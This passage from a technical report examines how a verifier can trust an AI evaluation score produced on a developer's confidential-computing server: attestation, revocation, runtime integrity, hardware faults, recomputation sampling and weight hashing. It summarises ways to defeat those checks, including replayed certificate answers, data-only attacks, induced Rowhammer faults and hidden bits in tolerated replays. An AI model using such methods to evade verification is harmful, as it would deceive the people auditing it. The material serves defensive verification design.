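Revocation handles cases that a minimum version can't, such as a stolen key. NVIDIA's checking program sends the serial numbers of the chip's certificates to NVIDIA's servers using the Online Certificate Status Protocol. The servers return a signed status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", with a timestamp and usually an expiry time. The program runs the same check on the certificates for NVIDIA's manifests, so the company can withdraw its approval of a driver or firmware version as well as of a chip.

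The program runs inside the virtual machine on A's server, so its messages travel over A's network. A can't forge NVIDIA's answer, but it can block the request or replay an earlier "good" answer that hasn't expired. The program therefore has to treat a missing answer as a failure, and it should put a nonce in each request and check that the answer contains it. Better still, the program can send the certificates to B, and B can ask NVIDIA from its own computer.

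Revocation also has limits that no protocol can fix. NVIDIA can revoke a stolen key only after somebody discovers the theft, and A wouldn't report its own theft. If A's country is a rival of the United States, A may also fear that the American government would press NVIDIA to revoke its GPUs to stop a test or embarrass it. If the roles were reversed, B might fear that NVIDIA would decline to revoke an American developer's key. The two sides could agree that a revocation suspends the test until both have seen the reason, so that it doesn't automatically count as evidence of cheating.

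### Who approves an update

Every update changes the numbers or hashes that B expects, so someone has to decide when a new value becomes acceptable. Cloud customers usually leave that decision to the manufacturer or the cloud company. A and B can't leave it to them as easily, because each may suspect that the other has influence over the manufacturer.

Freezing the versions avoids that suspicion but leaves unpatched any flaw that researchers find later. At least seven flaws in SEV-SNP that a host can exploit through software became public between February 2025 and November 2026, or about one every three months. They were the microcode flaw, Fabricked, Staleus, Mior, Skyfall (which can read a virtual machine's secrets), StackWarp (which Unmitigated Risk includes in its timeline), and the flaw described in *RMPocalypse* (2025), which affected every AMD processor with SEV-SNP.

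Accepting every update immediately closes these holes fastest, but it also lets whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key change the firmware the agreement relies on. Reviewers can catch some bad changes to the test program or the kernel, because both sides can read the source. They catch far fewer in closed firmware, where they can compare the new file with the old one but may not understand the differences.

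The manufacturers' secrecy makes updates harder to review. AMD released the Fabricked fix for fifth-generation processors on 26 November 2025 and explained it on 14 April 2026, 139 days later. For the flaw that requires bit 5, the wait on third-generation processors was 252 days. Reviewers had to either trust AMD and approve the updates without knowing their purpose, or leave the flaws open until AMD explained them.

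| Rule | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any version the manufacturer signs | The shortest time with a known hole | Trust in the manufacturer and in any government that can compel it |
| Wait for a fixed review period | Time to compare the new files and hear of faulty updates | A known hole stays open during the review |
| Require approval from both sides | Neither side can introduce a version alone | Either side can block a repair |
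| Let every approval expire | Nobody can keep an old version by stalling | Testing stops if the two sides don't renew |

How much a review period matters depends on how often B tests. If a new flaw appears about every three months and each review takes 30 days, a continuously monitored server would spend about a third of its time with a publicly known flaw, even if every repair were ready the day its flaw became public. If B tests only twice a year, it can wait until no review is pending.

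Under double approval, A gains from delaying an update whenever the old version has a hole it can use. The agreement could require both signatures to add a version to the accepted list but only one to remove it, so that B could remove a vulnerable version on the day it read the bulletin. The list itself needs a serial number and an expiry date, as Intel's lists have, so that A can't present an old edition. The drawback is that either side could halt testing by removing every version, so the agreement would need to limit how long a halt may last before it counts as a refusal to be tested.

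B should also keep the complete report and compare its version numbers with later bulletins, because flaws exist before anyone announces them. If A's server had produced the 71% in October 2026, B would have learned about Mior only in November, after accepting the score. If a newly announced flaw could have changed the score, B can ask for a new test on a repaired server. The test would need new questions, because A might have read the first set.

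## Judging what happened after launch

Suppose the chip measures A's virtual machine at 09:00 on Monday and B's test takes 40 hours, ending at 01:00 on Wednesday. If A takes control of the test program at noon on Monday, a report signed on Wednesday will contain the same launch measurement as one signed at 09:01 on Monday.

### How the machine can change during the run

The test program reads A's weights and later the answers A's model writes. A bug in how it handles either could let A prepare data that changes what the program does while it runs. *Integrity, Attestation, and Auditing of Program Execution* (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) surveys such attacks. In control-flow hijacking, the attacker makes a program run its own instructions in an order its developers never intended. In a data-only attack, the instructions run in a permitted order but the attacker has changed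 a value they use, which here could be the count of correct answers. Both attacks leave the files on disk unchanged, so their hashes still match. Trail of Bits' 28 findings in Meta's system suggest that B should expect some bugs in the agreed software too.

Programs on the GPU have the same weakness. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier attack in which a GPU program ran a function it should never have called, even though its file was unaltered. The paper, written mostly by NVIDIA researchers, describes existing GPU attestation as limited to checks at load time.

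A virtual machine can also load new software after its launch measurement, such as kernel modules, services and newly mapped code (Mao and Chang, 2026, *PS-UIE*).

A can reset a GPU, detach it, or assign it to another virtual machine. Gu and colleagues report that the GPU's security processor can delete all session keys and wipe the memory before a reset exposes it to the host. This protects B's questions, but the old attestation report doesn't cover the GPU's state after the reset. Changes to the GPU's confidential-mode setting take effect only at a reset, so a test program that resumed without checking might be using an unprotected GPU.

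A new driver can change the GPU's firmware, because NVIDIA usually ships the control processor's firmware with the driver. It can also change the protection. Gu and colleagues found that earlier drivers signed memory-wiping commands with a key they also used for other work, while the latest ones use separate keys for wiping. B's judgement of one driver version therefore doesn't carry over to the next.

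### Runtime registers

On Intel TDX, the runtime registers can record software that the virtual machine loads after launch. Software extends a register by writing a 48-byte hash to a file (Linux kernel documentation, 2025). In one intended use, described in the Linux kernel's *tsm* patches (2025), software hashes a container image (an application packaged with the files it needs) and extends the register with that hash before starting the application, so a malicious application can't erase the record of its own loading.

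Suppose the register holds r₂ after the virtual machine has loaded and recorded the kernel *a* and the test program *b*. If someone then loads another program *c* and the software records it, the register becomes H(r₂ ‖ H(*c*)) and B sees the difference in the next report. If A instead exploits a bug to change *b* in memory, nothing is loaded, so the register stays at r₂. It also stays at r₂ if A has taken over the kernel and loads *c* without recording it.

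An unexpected register value is therefore a good reason for B to stop the test, but an expected value shows only that nobody recorded an extra load.

AMD's processors don't have these registers. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a research paper with the same name as the registry of witnessed machines, notes that SEV-SNP measures only the launch, while Arm's equivalent of TDX has extendable registers like Intel's. On AMD, a small service inside the virtual machine can keep such registers in software. SEV-SNP allows up to four privilege levels within one virtual machine, and a service at the highest level can protect its memory from the operating system below it. B then has to read the service's code and confirm that the launch measurement covers it.

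### Logging files and blocking unlisted ones

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files as the operating system loads them, and can log the hashes or compare them with approved values. A log is more useful than a register alone because it shows which file was unexpected. But the operating system does the hashing, and Mao and Chang point out that nobody can trust the results once an attacker has compromised it.

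PS-UIE moves the decision on whether code may run to a monitor at the highest privilege level of an AMD virtual machine. Before Linux lets the CPU run code from a file, it calls the monitor, which hashes the code, checks a signed list and allows or refuses execution. The monitor adds each decision to a log and extends a software register with the log entry's hash, so B can detect deleted or reordered entries.

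The checks make a 4-kilobyte program take 11% longer to start and a 1-megabyte program take about nine times as long. The delay occurs when code loads, so it would hardly matter in a 40-hour test that loads its software once.

The monitor has limits that matter to B. Mao and Chang assume that the guest's kernel sends every request to the monitor, so a compromised kernel could load code without the monitor's approval. The monitor also hashes only the parts of a file that the CPU will execute. The CPU treats GPU programs as data, so this check could miss a changed one. After approving a program, the monitor does not check what happens to the program's data in memory.

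### Locking the machine

The virtual machine can also refuse to load anything new after a set point. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) describes a design in which the machine can start privileged programs at first, then permanently freezes one runtime register and rejects privileged programs from that point on.

Ordinary applications can still start and stop under this design. Its developers chose not to record them in the register, because the register's value would change constantly and a verifier would need the full history of every application to check it. Instead, the report's 64-byte field holds a hash identifying the application and any value the verifier supplies.

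B's test runs only one application, so B can ask for a stricter lock, in which the agreed image loads and records everything it needs and then blocks all further code. B must check the source code to confirm that the lock cannot be undone, because A has an incentive to bypass it.

Lindenmeier and colleagues note that AI frameworks such as PyTorch sometimes compile GPU programs while they run, and that a strict lock would block this, so A and B would have to compile these programs in advance. The lock also prevents repairs. If AMD or NVIDIA disclosed a serious flaw in the twelfth hour, B would have to accept the risk or abandon the run.

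A lock does nothing about bugs in code that the machine has already loaded.

### Attesting again

B can also request new reports during the run. A second CPU report repeats the launch measurement, so the useful fields are those that can change, including the firmware versions now running and, on TDX, the runtime registers. New GPU reports give B another set of the 64 measurement records and show whether the same eight GPUs are still attached.

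To detect altered code, something has to hash the memory again. *PDRIMA* (2025) does this in enclaves on Arm processors. It checks a component again when more than a set interval has passed since the last check:

current time − time of last check > interval

A runtime integrity check hashes only the parts of a program that should never change. It compares the new hash with the one from loading time and, if they differ, blocks the request or raises an alarm. This catches altered instructions but not an altered count of correct answers, because the count is supposed to change.

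An attacker can also alter the code and restore it between checks. If the code is altered for six minutes of an hour, one check at a random moment in that hour has a 10% chance of catching it. If the attacker did this in ten different hours, the chance of being caught at least once would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the checks ran on a fixed timetable, the attacker could avoid them all.

An altered program must not be able to control the check meant to detect the alteration. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) keeps the measuring code and its records in a protected part of the application's own memory, and argues that they stay reliable even after the rest of the application is compromised. The design still relies on a measurement at load time to show that nobody replaced the application or removed the measuring instructions, so evidence about the running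 program depends on sound launch evidence.

### Recording the path a program takes

Control-flow attestation records the order in which a program runs its instructions. *C-FLAT* (2016) introduced it for small embedded devices. The device combines each step into one hash, and the verifier compares the result with the hashes of permitted paths.

Suppose the test program compares an answer with the marking key and adds one to the count if they match. If A makes the program jump straight to the addition, the recorded path contains a step that the source code doesn't allow, and B can detect it. If A instead changes the stored answer to match the key, the program follows a permitted path and the record looks normal. Control-flow attestation generally can't detect this data-only attack.

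A single hash is also hard to interpret, because a large program has too many possible paths. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) reports that most recent systems send the full log instead. Some also pause the program until the verifier confirms receipt. Pausing would help B, because A controls the network and could otherwise discard a damaging log while the test continued.

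WarpGuard, by Lindenmeier and colleagues, extends the method to programs that use both a CPU and a GPU. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so WarpGuard keeps one record for each group of 32 threads that run in step. It also records which GPU program the CPU launched, from which point in the CPU's code, and with what settings. A verifier could use this information to notice that someone had swapped one genuine model for another.

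Their tests used a small NVIDIA Jetson board and eight image-processing models. Recording every function call made the models 1.9 to 6.9 times slower, and recording every block of instructions made them 15.5 to 120 times slower. B's 40-hour run would take 76 to 276 hours with function calls recorded, or 26 to 200 days with instruction blocks recorded. A large language model on a server might slow down by a different factor. The researchers found that most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tools they used to insert the recording code.

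WarpGuard is a prototype that collects the CPU's record but doesn't check it, and a person has to compare the launches with the permitted list. Its GPU records are also stored in memory that a compromised GPU program might alter. The tests ran on a Jetson board, which has no confidential mode, so they don't show whether the method would work on A's server. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler turns off its GPU tracing in confidential mode to avoid leaking protected data.

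### Recording the inputs instead

Huang, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *EXIA*, observe that memory-corruption attacks begin with an unexpected write, so they record everything that enters the application from outside. A more privileged part of the enclave hashes each input, in order, into a running measurement. A verifier who knows the inputs can calculate the expected measurement and compare it with the recorded one.

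The method added 0.47% to the training time of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. It can detect data-only attacks that start with an unexpected input, which control-flow records can miss. It doesn't protect against bugs triggered by expected inputs, which Huang and colleagues class as reliability problems.

B knows its own questions but not A's weights, so it can't calculate the whole measurement alone. A could give B the hashes of the weight files as they enter the program, and B could use them to confirm that nothing else came in. But A made the weight files and could have put a harmful input in one that B has agreed to accept, so B can't treat the program's reliability and its security as separate questions.

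### Traffic between the CPU and an H100

Attestation records don't describe the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU during the run. Gu and colleagues examined that traffic on an H100 and found that the firewall cut the share of register fields that returned values to the host from 7.94% to 0.02%.

The table gives their findings on the six paths through the shared memory that the host can read and change.

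| Path | What the host could still see or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Queue positions and message headers, which can reveal the type of some commands; the order, repetition or omission of commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | An indication of transfer size, because 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less |
| Reports of memory faults | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
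| Management of memory shared by CPU and GPU | Queue pointers and completion signals on the channel that sets up the others |
| Wiping of freed memory | The wiping commands, which are readable but signed; the signals that report completion |
| CUDA | Unknown, because the runtime and user-mode driver are closed source |

The payloads of commands, memory transfers and fault reports were encrypted, so these leaks would not directly give A the questions. The ability to reorder or drop commands matters more for the 71%, although Gu and colleagues don't report using it to change a computation's result. They also think signatures would stop the GPU from running altered commands on the channel that sets up the others. B shouldn't treat a completion signal on the wiping path as proof that the GPU has erased its memory.

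The CUDA path matters most to B because it carries the weights, the questions and the programs that run the model. The researchers saw CUDA request encryption keys and inferred what it should protect with them, but they couldn't see whether it did. They recommend encrypting the exposed command data and hiding timing differences.

The tests also covered only the H100, and they used one GPU at a time because the test machine didn't then support confidential mode across several.

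### What B should attest over 40 hours

B should divide the questions into 40 batches, encrypt each with its own key, and release one key each hour, only after a successful attestation. If attestation fails after B has released the seventeenth key, A may have seen 17 batches but not the other 23.

The test program should also keep a running hash of the model's answers:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(answers to batch *i*))

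Each hourly report has H(nonce ‖ exporter ‖ cᵢ) in its 64-byte field, so A can't later change the answers to an earlier batch without contradicting a report B already holds.

| When | What B requires | What should stop the test |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | A restarts the server and starts the virtual machine from the agreed image | A offers a machine that is already running |
| Hour 0 | A CPU report, eight GPU reports and evidence that the lock is on | Any mismatch |
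| One random moment in each hour | A new hash of the test program's code in memory, made by a more privileged service | A different hash, or a late reply |
| End of each hour | A new CPU report and eight new GPU reports | A changed register, a different GPU, or a missing reply |
| After a GPU reset, driver reload or lost connection | A full new attestation, and new questions for the interrupted batch | A refuses, or can't explain repeated interruptions |
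| Hour 40 | The last hourly reports, with the score added to the hash | Answers that don't match the running hash |

The restart matters because leftover state can affect a GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that earlier programs could leave a GPU running slowly while it appeared fully busy. In one early run, this made a 2% slowdown look like 16%.

The schedule produces 41 CPU reports and 328 GPU reports. On AMD, the CPU reports are less informative unless the virtual machine includes a service that keeps runtime registers.

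None of these reports would reveal a data-only attack on the count of correct answers. B can avoid that risk by receiving the answers from the enclave over the attested connection and marking them on its own computer. If A doesn't want B to see the answers, a separate program in the enclave can mark them and accept only one letter per question. A's model would then have almost no way to exploit a bug in the marking program.

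The program that loads the weights is harder to protect because it has to read a very large file that A prepared. If the program has a bug, A might exploit it to leak the questions or substitute answers while every hourly report still matches. B should insist on a simple file format and a short loading program, and have its reviewers read that program more closely than any other part of the agreed software.

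## Checking that the computation was carried out correctly

Even if A's server passes every check so far, the 71% can still be wrong, because the chip signs whatever hash the test program gives it.

The agreed program may contain a mistake, a GPU may compute wrongly without raising an error, or someone may deliberately cause such errors. B has to distinguish these causes because a check that catches one can miss another.

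| Cause of the wrong score | Rerun on the same GPUs | Rerun on other GPUs | Marking the answers with a second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the marking program | Repeats the mistake | Repeats the mistake | Catches it, unless both programs share the mistake |
| Faulty GPU | Catches it sometimes | Catches it | Misses it |
| Faults that A induces | Catches it unless A induces the same fault again | Catches it if A can't interfere with those GPUs | Misses it |

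### Mistakes in the program

Suppose B's test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions and A's model answers 750 correctly. In 40 of those 750 answers, it writes "(C)" where the marking program accepts only "C", so the program reports a score of 71% instead of 75%. Every rerun gives 71% again, because the program does exactly what its code specifies.

B can find such mistakes before the test by giving the marking program answers whose marks it already knows, written in every form a model might use. After the test, a second program by a different author can mark the same answers, and a person can read those the two programs mark differently. B should check its own marking key as well, because an error there also produces a wrong score with a valid signature.

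Software errors can look like hardware faults, and vice versa. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced an alarm from ByteDance's tool for finding faulty GPUs to training software that had read invalid data and written outside its own memory. *SDCs in the Wild*, by a second ByteDance team (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes the more common confusion, in which a hardware fault looks like a software error. In one case, a faulty GPU corrupted a count, the training program crashed several steps later, and the error message pointed to correct code. Engineers often spend days or weeks looking for bugs in such cases.

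### Hardware that computes wrongly

Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. An enclave doesn't prevent it because the faulty circuits are behind the GPU's firewall.

Two 2021 studies drew attention to the problem in CPUs. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues reported that Google was finding a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* reported that Facebook (now Meta) began looking for such faults in 2018 and found hundreds of CPUs that computed wrongly across its hundreds of thousands of servers.

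Later figures, which also cover AI chips, are higher. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres cause silent corruption, whatever the type of chip. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 platforms. They regard these figures as lower bounds because their tests can't trigger every fault. Meta (2025), in an engineering post on its AI hardware, also puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices. The older kind of random error, caused by radiation, affected about one device per million.

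Lei and colleagues measured how often faults occur during real work. Their detection tool ran on ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure, such as an invalid number in the training loss. As a rough comparison, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that silent corruption caused six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 model. With 16,000 GPUs, that is one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours, compared with one incident per 1.9 million at ByteDance. Meta's lower rate makes sense, because it includes only faults that stopped the job.

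Ma and colleagues also ran identical training on 15 faulty machines and on healthy ones. During pretraining, the loss on every faulty machine looked almost the same as on a healthy machine, but the model's weights drifted away from the correct values. When the researchers trained an existing model on a set of reading-comprehension questions, most of the faulty machines produced a normal result. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end and the finished model answered every question wrong, while the model from the healthy machine scored 91%.

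A verifier can't rely on the GPU's own readings to detect these faults. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs and found that error counters, status registers, clock speeds and temperatures looked the same as on healthy ones. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in testing before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year after deployment, so a GPU that passed inspection when A bought it may be faulty now.

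Checking the output for impossible values doesn't help much either. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. Only 1% of the corrupted values were infinities or "not a number", which software usually checks for. About half were zeros, and the rest were ordinary-looking wrong numbers.

B's test uses eight GPUs for 40 hours, or 320 GPU-hours, so at ByteDance's rate the chance of an incident is about 1 in 6,000. The true chance is probably somewhat higher, because the tool checked only a sample of the matrix products. An incident would also have to affect many answers to matter. A fault that replaces a model's answer with a random choice out of four lowers the expected score on that question from 0.71 to 0.25, so about 22 of 1,000 answers would have to be random to move the total by one percentage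 point. Accidental faults are therefore a small risk for B's test, but they are close to certain under an agreement that covers months of training on thousands of GPUs.

### Faults that someone induces

Accidental faults are rare, but A owns the server and may be able to make faults common. According to Meta, silent faults depend on a chip's voltage, frequency and temperature, all of which the host influences. A could also install a GPU it knows is defective. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) lists induced faults among the practical attacks that have broken both Intel and AMD CPU enclaves.

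Rowhammer is the best-documented way to induce faults in GPU memory. Rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells can flip bits in adjacent rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first such attack on NVIDIA GPUs. The attack reduced the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%.

NVIDIA's main recommended defence was error correction, in which the GPU stores a short check code beside the data. For every 16 bytes, the code can repair one flipped bit and detect two. The early attacks caused so few flips that this was enough. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then produced up to 23,500 times as many flips as *GPUHammer* and defeated error correction on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. They report three effects:

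| Flipped bits in 16 bytes | What error correction does | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| One | Repairs the value | None |
| Two | Detects the error but can't repair it | The GPU stops until someone resets it, about once an hour under attack; programs can use the wrong value for about 10 milliseconds first |
| Three | May "repair" the data to another wrong value | Silent corruption |

Lin and colleagues used these errors to take control of the whole system while error correction was on. An attacker with that much control could raise or lower a score, whereas random flips in a model's weights mostly lower it.

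The attack doesn't transfer directly to A's server. Lin and colleagues tested four workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory, while the H100 and B200 use high-bandwidth memory. The attacker also needs to run its own program on the GPU, which the locked image should prevent. B should still require error correction. If programs can read each GPU's count of repaired errors, B should also have the test program add it to the hourly report. A rising count during the test would be a reason to stop.

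### Running the work twice

The simplest check is to do the computation twice and compare the results. According to Tung and colleagues, detecting an error this way takes twice the original work, and correcting one by majority vote takes three times. For B, that means 80 or 120 hours on A's server instead of 40.

The second run should use different GPUs, because a defective GPU that fails on most replays may make the same mistake twice. Among the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the share of exact replays that went wrong ranged from 100% to one in 100 million. A GPU near the low end of that range will almost certainly compute correctly the second time, so comparing the two runs reveals the first error, but testing the GPU itself finds no fault.

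Companies that train large models save money by repeating only part of the work. Meta describes a method that repeats randomly chosen training steps on separate "shadow" machines and halts if the results differ. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) describes a method that repeats the latest training step only when a lightweight detector finds something suspicious. This effectively limited the harm from deliberately injected faults in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

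### Checksums for matrix products

By one estimate that Monfared and colleagues cite, more than 90% of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and there is a much cheaper way to check that part. Suppose the GPU has to multiply

A = (1 2; 3 4) and B = (5 6; 7 8),

where a semicolon separates rows. The correct product is C = (19 22; 43 50), and its rows add up to 41 and 93. The program can calculate those sums without C. It adds up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplies A by that column: 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93. If the GPU returns 51 in the last position, the second row adds up to 94 and the program has caught the error.

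Two errors can cancel out. If the GPU returns 44 and 49 in the second row, the sum is still 93. The program can guard against this by choosing a column *r* of random zeros and ones after the GPU has returned C, then comparing C*r* with A(B*r*). If C is wrong, the difference D between C and the true product has a non-zero entry *d* in some column *j*. Changing *r*ⱼ from 0 to 1 changes one entry of D*r* by *d*, so that entry can be zero for at most one of the two choices. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2. If the program repeats the check with 20 independently chosen columns, the probability that a wrong product passes every time is below one in a million.

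For two matrices of size *n* × *n*, ordinary multiplication takes about *n*³ steps, and checking with each random column takes 3*n*². With *n* = 4,096, checking with 20 columns takes about 1/68 as many steps as repeating the multiplication. The CPU enclave could do this, giving B a check on the GPU that doesn't depend on the GPU's own arithmetic.

This reasoning assumes exact arithmetic, but GPUs round their results, so C*r* and A(B*r*) differ slightly even on a healthy chip. The program therefore has to ignore small differences, which means it can miss small faults. Ma and colleagues found that checksums didn't reliably detect the faults on their 15 machines. Lei and colleagues had more success by adding up the checksums in 32-bit precision. With the common 16-bit format, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger to be detected at the same rate. They treat a large difference as a possible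 fault, then replay the computation and compare the two results bit by bit. Together with other checks, this slowed ByteDance's training by 0.86%. On eight machines with known faults, their tool caught all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostics caught two.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of computation would let A's server show that an answer follows from a particular program, particular weights and B's question. B could check the proof quickly without seeing the weights or trusting A's chips. If a rounding error or a faulty GPU caused a wrong step, the proof would fail.

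Generating a proof is slow because the server has to turn every step of the model into equations over whole numbers and process all of them, which takes many times more work than running the model. If it took 1,000 times as long, proving B's whole test would occupy the same server for more than four and a half years, and proving ten randomly chosen answers would take about 17 days. A proof also shows only that the server followed the program, so the marking program that rejects "(C)" would still give the wrong score, with a valid proof.

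### The recomputation check

B can also use sampling without any proofs. In a recomputation check, A logs every response with the question, the settings and the random numbers the model used. B then picks some responses at random, and a machine elsewhere generates them again. B must choose only after A has committed to the log, and the running hash in the hourly reports already provides that commitment. The rerun needs A's weights, so it should happen at a site that both sides control.

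If a share *p* of the responses is wrong, one random check misses with probability 1 − *p*. All *k* checks miss with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one wrong response is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Share of responses that are wrong | 10 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks | 600 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99% |
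| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 45% |

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) relies on this in a design for checking whole data centres, where 3,200 checks would detect misreporting at a rate of 0.1% with 96% probability. A 95% chance of catching at least one wrong response takes about 3/*p* checks. A short log needs fewer. If five of B's 1,000 responses are wrong, checking 300 different responses catches at least one with probability 83%.

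B needs far fewer checks than the lower rows show. To raise a true score of 46% to 71%, A would have to falsify a quarter of the responses, and ten checks would catch at least one false response 94% of the time. If only 0.5% of responses are wrong, they can't move the score by more than half a point. Hundreds of checks make sense for other purposes, such as finding a few forbidden jobs among millions of permitted ones.

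### Why honest reruns differ

The formula assumes that B can recognise a wrong response, but two honest runs of a language model can produce different text.

Running a model twice on the same input can produce different text, partly because of deliberate randomness. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often picks each token at random according to calculated probabilities. Logging the random numbers and reusing them in the second run removes this source of difference.

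Rounding is harder to remove, because it makes the result of an addition depend on the order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the 1 is rounded away in the first step. Subtracting first gives 1. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change with its internal timing, the number of requests it handles together, or how the software divides the work among GPUs. Zheng and colleagues found that moving a healthy training job from 64 GPUs to 128 changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

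If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the response can change too.

Software can largely prevent healthy GPUs from giving different results. Zheng and colleagues fixed the random numbers, the order of additions and the order of communication, and their healthy GPUs then gave bit-for-bit identical results. This changed training speed by less than 0.01%. Ma and colleagues confirmed that all their healthy machines produced identical results once the software fixed the order of instructions. B should therefore insist that the agreed program is deterministic, that it handles a fixed number of questions at a time, and that the recomputation uses the same model of GPU and the same software.

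### Setting a tolerance

If an exact match isn't possible, B has to decide how much difference to accept. Recent tools for detecting faulty hardware set that limit by first measuring normal variation. *TrainSDC (2026)* describes a detector whose threshold was set from 200 fault-free training steps. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 further fault-free steps (0.06%). It caught 71% of the injected faults in one small model and 63% in another, but only about 42% of faults that corrupted ten values. Lei and colleagues compare GPUs doing the same kind of work and raise a warning when one GPU's checksum error is, for example, a million times larger than nearly all the others'.

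For language models, the rerun should follow the logged response instead of generating a new one. The machine reads A's response one token at a time and checks whether the model would have chosen each token with the logged random numbers. A rounding difference then affects one token and not the rest of the text. B can first run this check on responses known to be computed correctly, measure how often the tokens disagree, and set the allowed mismatch rate just above that.

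Tolerating any mismatches makes cheating easier. Suppose honest reruns produce a mismatch in one response out of 1,000. In 600 checks of an honest log, B would see at least one mismatch 45% of the time, so one mismatch isn't enough evidence to accuse A. If B accuses A only after finding four, it will wrongly accuse an honest A about 0.3% of the time. But if 0.5% of the responses are also false, B has just under a 50% chance of finding four mismatches. If honest reruns matched exactly, the same 600 checks would give B a 95% chance of catching a false response.

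A tolerance also lets whoever controls the server hide messages. When either of two tokens would pass, the choice between them can encode one bit. Cankaya and colleagues do not design the replay itself, but they cite earlier work, including a 2025 study by Karvonen and colleagues, on why replays must remove this choice.

### When a check fails

A mismatch doesn't show whether A cheated or a GPU failed. B should have a third machine recompute the same response, and have the original GPU repeat the computation many times, since a defective GPU may make errors only occasionally. Lei and colleagues ran a small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run differed.

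Whether the mismatched answers are correct is also evidence about the cause. Suppose ten logged answers differ from the recomputed ones, and all ten logged answers are correct. A fault that picked randomly among four choices would get all ten right less than once in a million times, so B can reject a faulty GPU as the explanation.

Errors that lower the score are harder to judge, because real hardware faults also lower it. If B is testing for dangerous abilities, A benefits from a low score and can blame the hardware for it. B should then treat the result as missing, replace the GPU, and rerun the test with new questions.

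## Checking that the attested weights are the ones that matter

If the eight GPUs computed every answer correctly, the 71% is a true score for one file of weights. B still has to find out which file that was and whether A uses it anywhere else.

The launch measurement usually can't identify the weights file, because A's server reads it from disk after the chip has finished measuring. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends that the enclave program be a generic loader, which decrypts and runs whatever weights the model's owner supplies. The launch measurement is then the same for every model the loader runs.

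### Getting the weights into the report

The measured program can hash the weights as it loads them and put the hash in the report. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes an open-source server that does this, using the 64-byte field, a runtime register or the operating system's log of file hashes. B can believe the hash because B has read the code that computes it. But the program must hash the same bytes that it sends to the GPUs. If it hashes the file on disk and then reads the file again, A could swap the file between the reads.

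The other solution is to fix the expected hash at launch. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to AI models in enclaves, splits a weight file into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each block. It then hashes those hashes in groups of 128, and repeats this until a single 32-byte root hash remains. The root hash goes into the kernel's start-up options, which the launch measurement covers. Whenever the server reads a block, the kernel recomputes the hashes from that block up to the root, and returns an error if the result doesn't match. Checking one block of a 140-gigabyte file, which has about 34 million blocks, takes only five hashes.

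In Tinfoil's tests, these checks made loading from a fast drive about 80% slower and had no effect on speed once the weights were in GPU memory. Hashing a whole 100-gigabyte file on a CPU takes several minutes, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). Neither delay matters in a 40-hour test. B should prefer Tinfoil's method because A has to name the root hash before the test, and B can work out from that hash which launch measurement to expect.

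If A's model were public, B could download the weights and compute the hash itself. Because A keeps its weights private, B can only compare hashes to learn whether two machines loaded the same file. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which is about providers that substitute one model for another, treats a private model's name as an alias for one hash. The attested hash is therefore useful to B only alongside a second hash, from a machine where A actually uses the model.

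### The design of Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for that comparison. A model provider supplies the weights and an auditor supplies the test. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested. Each step runs in an enclave that generates a new key pair and attests its public key. The provider and the auditor check that attestation before they encrypt anything with the key.

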